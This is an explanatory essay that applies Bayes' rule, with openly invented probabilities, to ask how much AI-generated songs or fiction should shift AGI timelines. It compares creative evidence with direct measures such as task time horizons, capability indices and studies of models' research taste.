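Marcus and Brundage will settle their bet by counting the tasks that AI can do. A forecaster also has to decide how much each creative success or failure matters for AGI, and Bayes' rule is the standard way to do so. It starts from the forecaster's belief before the news and two probabilities: how likely the news was if the hypothesis is true, and how likely it was if the hypothesis is false. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio, and the rule is:

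odds after the news = odds before the news × likelihood ratio

News that was equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should change nothing, however impressive it is.

### One song under two views

Every probability in this example is invented. A forecaster gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within five years, or odds of 3 to 7. Then an AI-generated song passes a strict blind test, in which experienced listeners cannot tell it from new work by leading songwriters.

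Suppose music requires general intelligence. The song would then be a sign that developers were close to AGI, so the forecaster might have given it a probability of 0.6 if AGI is near and 0.1 otherwise. Strictly, this view implies that any machine able to write the song is already an AGI. The 0.1 allows for a badly designed test or a songwriter who secretly helped. The likelihood ratio is 6, so the odds rise to 18 to 7, and the chance of AGI within five years rises to 72%.

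Now suppose music is a separable skill that a specialist company could master regardless of progress in the rest of AI. The song might then have had a probability of 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.8 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is only 1.125, which raises the chance that AGI is near to 33%.

| View of music | Song passes if AGI is near | Song passes if AGI is not near | Chance of AGI after a pass | Chance of AGI after a failure |
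|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires general intelligence | 0.6 | 0.1 | 72% | 16% |
| Separable skill | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% | 18% |
| Equal weight on both | 0.75 | 0.45 | 42% | 16% |

The last row describes a forecaster who is unsure which view is right and starts with 50% on each. Under the first view, the song had a 25% chance (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.1), and under the second it had an 83% chance (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8). The weight on the first view therefore falls from 50% to 23%, which is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.83). The new forecast of 42% is the weighted average of 72% and 33%, using the new weights.

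The song is therefore mainly evidence against the view that music requires general intelligence, and only secondarily evidence that AGI will arrive soon. Hofstadter reacted similarly to Deep Blue, giving up his claim about chess without concluding that machines were nearly as intelligent as people.

A failed test would lower the forecast to between 16% and 18% in all three rows. For someone who thinks music is separable, a failure would move the forecast more than a pass would, because that person expected the song to pass.

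Forecasters should also avoid counting the same news twice. A company that can make one such song can probably make another whether or not AGI is near, so the ratio for a second song should be close to 1. Under the first view, applying the ratio of 6 again instead would raise the chance of AGI to 94%.

Existing AI songs justify smaller changes to a timeline than this imaginary one would, because the human songs in the listening tests were mostly by little-known artists. A forecaster who already expected specialized systems such as Suno to do this well has little reason to change their timeline at all.

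### If originality does not appear

Machines might also keep making competent songs without producing anything that other artists want to take up. A forecaster who thinks AGI could come before originality might give this outcome a probability of 0.7 if AGI is near and 0.8 otherwise (again, invented numbers). Seeing it would then lower the forecaster's chance of AGI within five years from 30% to 27%. Under the same assumptions, the probability that machines become original is 0.3 if AGI is near and 0.2 otherwise, so seeing that instead would raise the chance from 30% to 39%.

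The absence of originality has little effect on a timeline because the forecaster expected it whether AGI is near or far. Even someone whose definition of AGI includes every skill can conclude only that AGI has not arrived yet. Whether it will arrive within five years depends on how quickly machines could acquire the skills they lack.

### Measuring general ability directly

Creative evidence is less useful to a forecaster who can measure general models directly. In another invented example, an index of general ability has an 80% chance of a high reading if AGI is near and 20% otherwise. A passing song is 90% likely when the reading is high and 30% likely when it is low, whether or not AGI is near.

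A forecaster who starts at 30% and hears only about the song should move to 44%. One who sees only a high reading on the index should move to 63% and stay there after hearing about the song, because the song is evidence of general progress that the index has already measured. The song should change that forecast only if it is connected to AGI in a way the index doesn't measure.

One direct measure is an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon is also much shorter when the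 required success rate is higher. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. No score on the index corresponds to AGI, so a forecaster has to guess how many more points AGI would require.

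The third measure is how much AI research AI systems already do. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how much AI must speed up AI research before progress can accelerate without more people or computing power. They put the threshold at a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch's index. They estimate the current gain at about 9%, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and think the effect has been growing.

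These measures could miss that progress is narrow. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems might improve at the narrow skills AI research needs without improving at most economically valuable work, and Bengio and colleagues describe current abilities as "jagged". Creative tests could help detect this. If a general model kept getting better at proofs and code while its stories stayed the same, that would be some evidence of narrow progress. But tests of ordinary office work and freelance projects also measure breadth, and they cover more of what most definitions of AGI require.

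### What would change researchers' minds

AI researchers rarely mention art when they describe the evidence they are waiting for. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked which milestones might show that AI was starting to speed up its own development, and often asked what would change the researcher's mind. Programming ability came up eight times and demonstrations of autonomous research five times. A professor in China wanted to see a model write 10,000 lines of code without a mistake. A researcher at a nonprofit would have been impressed by a system that trained a language model almost entirely by itself.

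None of the milestones listed was a work of art, such as a song or novel. The closest came from a startup founder, who called models "spiky" because they did well in fields such as mathematics and much worse in others such as creative writing. The founder suggested that more even abilities would make rapid acceleration more likely, since a model could then improve itself in every necessary way. Creative writing was only an example of a weakness, and progress in another weak field could have counted just as much.

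The interviews were about automating AI research, so the researchers interviewed had little reason to bring up music. They were also not a random sample, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people, often through personal contacts. But others have chosen similar warning signs of AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments rethink long timelines if AI completes multi-week software projects by itself or largely automates more than half of AI research.

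### Research taste

Fifteen of the 25 researchers distinguished coming up with good research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Some called this ability "creativity" and others called it "research taste", which is skill at judging which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before the results are known. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it.

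The best argument that creative ability still matters to a timeline comes from research taste, the ability to choose which questions to study. A composer deciding which of ten melodies to develop and a scientist deciding which of ten questions to study have no quick way to check their choices. Both draw on their knowledge of earlier work and guess what other experts will come to value. If one ability underlies both choices, a machine that chose melodies well would have a skill that AI research needs and programming tests do not measure. If machines kept choosing badly in art, their progress in research might also stall once people had automated the routine work.

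*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) borrows the comparison from David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume argued that a standard of taste could emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges, and Kant described taste as a shared sense that takes account of how other people would judge. Tong and colleagues treat citations as the scientific community's verdict. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, and trained a preference model to predict which paper in each pair had more citations.

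Their best model chose correctly 82.7% of the time, compared with 69.7% before this training and 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general model. Their model did about as well on papers published after its training data ended. They then used the preference model to train a second model to propose research ideas, much as Google used listeners' choices to train its music generator.

Citations, however, have the same weakness as music charts. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, point out that citations also depend on the fame of the researchers, their laboratory and their journal. *TastyBench* used another citation measure and reached a different result, finding that models close to the best of 2025 were poor at predicting how quickly papers would gain citations. It also questioned whether citations are a good measure of taste.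 A model that predicts citations well may have learned which topics are popular, just as a model trained on listeners' choices may learn which songs will sell.

### Taste in timeline models

Some forecasters already include research taste in their calculations. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the group behind *AI 2027*, progress has three stages:

1. AI systems automate programming. The model estimates when this will happen by extending the trend in METR's time horizons and adjusting for factors such as the growth of computing power.
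2. AI systems become as good as the best human researcher at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. People are then no longer necessary for AI research.
3. The systems improve themselves. Progress can accelerate through better taste alone, provided that taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

As in Demski's scenario, no stage requires music or fiction. Artistic judgment is relevant to this model only if a forecaster can learn something from it about the second and third stages. The AI Futures Project also warns that only some of the model's numbers come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

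In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to replace one of the guesses with a measurement. They gave 20 models eight AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best expert's result was the standard for that problem.

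The measure of taste was how little computing a researcher needed to reach a given score. If an expert needed 20 hours of computing and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, although the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' multipliers had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But the models' final scores, regardless of speed, showed no such acceleration and doubled only about every 14.6 months.

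Jaffe and Sherburn then put the faster rate into the AI Futures Model. The share of simulations in which better taste alone could drive accelerating progress rose from 51% to 88%. The median date for superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations rather than forecasts.

The calculation assumes that unmeasured parts of taste, such as choosing which problems are worth solving, improve as fast as the measured parts. If they improve more slowly, the new dates are too early. Evidence from art could matter here because choosing a problem resembles deciding what to compose more closely than designing the next experiment does.

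### Can machines choose what to study?

Studies of how well models choose research directions have found much less impressive results than *TasteVal* did. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models saw pairs of proposals for AI safety research and predicted which one experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although they were among the best models at general tasks.

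Before they discussed the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues reached the human figure of 77% by keeping only pairs for which researchers felt confident after a discussion and gave clearly different scores. The test therefore measures taste where experts can agree and leaves out many of the decisions they find hardest. Because the test has only 92 pairs, each model's score also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

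Trehan and Chopra took the future directions recommended in 19 recent machine-learning papers and paired each with a plausible direction from a similar paper. Eight models chose between the two directions in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. They chose the original paper's direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. In a small pilot, people chose the original direction 61.1% of the time, but they saw each pair only once, so guessing would have given 50%. Nobody carried out both projects in a pair, so the original direction was not necessarily the better one.

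In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models each read recent papers on language processing, propose five small experiments per paper and rank them. Other AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three models judged the results. The experiment a model ranked first was judged the most valuable more often than a random pick would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that choosing by rank worked better than taking the experiment the model had written first.

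The proposals also had some of the sameness that other researchers have found in machine writing. About 44% matched an experiment on a list of obvious follow-ups, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, all eight attempts by the four larger models began with the same experiment. Still, AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new. The models had plenty of worthwhile ideas but more trouble telling which was best, like someone who generates 100 songs.

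*TasteVal* gives a reason for caution about concluding that machines lack the originality that human researchers have. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the machines' final solutions, and it found none with a major component new to the literature. The human experts' solutions contained none either. About 92% of the experts' solutions adjusted or combined known methods, and the other 8% modified one. Good AI research may often need little originality, as Demski argued, at least when someone else has chosen the problem.

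These studies show that current models have difficulty choosing research directions. None of them tested the same models' judgment of art, so they cannot show that this difficulty has the same cause as dull fiction or music.

### Experiments return a verdict

Critics of the link can reply that experiments eventually show whether a researcher chose well, whereas art has no equivalent test. A laboratory can record which experiments succeeded and train a model on the results. Jaffe and Sherburn tested part of the skill of choosing experiments by asking models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, and models have become steadily better at this since 2024. Predictions about new musical styles would take decades to check.

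This is a good objection for tactical taste. All the problems in *TasteVal* came with a quick and accurate score, so a model could correct a bad guess within hours. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With so few problems, the drops could be due to chance, and the experts had not worked without a score. But one would expect these results if models rely heavily on quick feedback, which would make their success at AI research a poor guide to their judgment in art.

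The difference between science and art is smaller for strategic taste. An experiment can show that a method works, but whether the problem was worth solving depends on what other researchers later do with the answer, just as a composer's influence depends on other composers. Some experiments also take so long or cost so much that a laboratory cannot try everything. A researcher whom Field and colleagues interviewed cited drug discovery, where testing an idea can take years.

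Researchers could test the link by asking many models to pick the better of two unpublished stories and the more promising of two research projects. Trained writers would judge the stories, and a laboratory would carry out both projects. More capable models would probably do better at both tasks, so researchers would need to compare models with the same score on a general index. If the models that chose better stories also chose better projects, forecasters would have a reason to follow AI-written fiction alongside the direct measures. Otherwise, success with stories would add little to what the index already shows about AI research.
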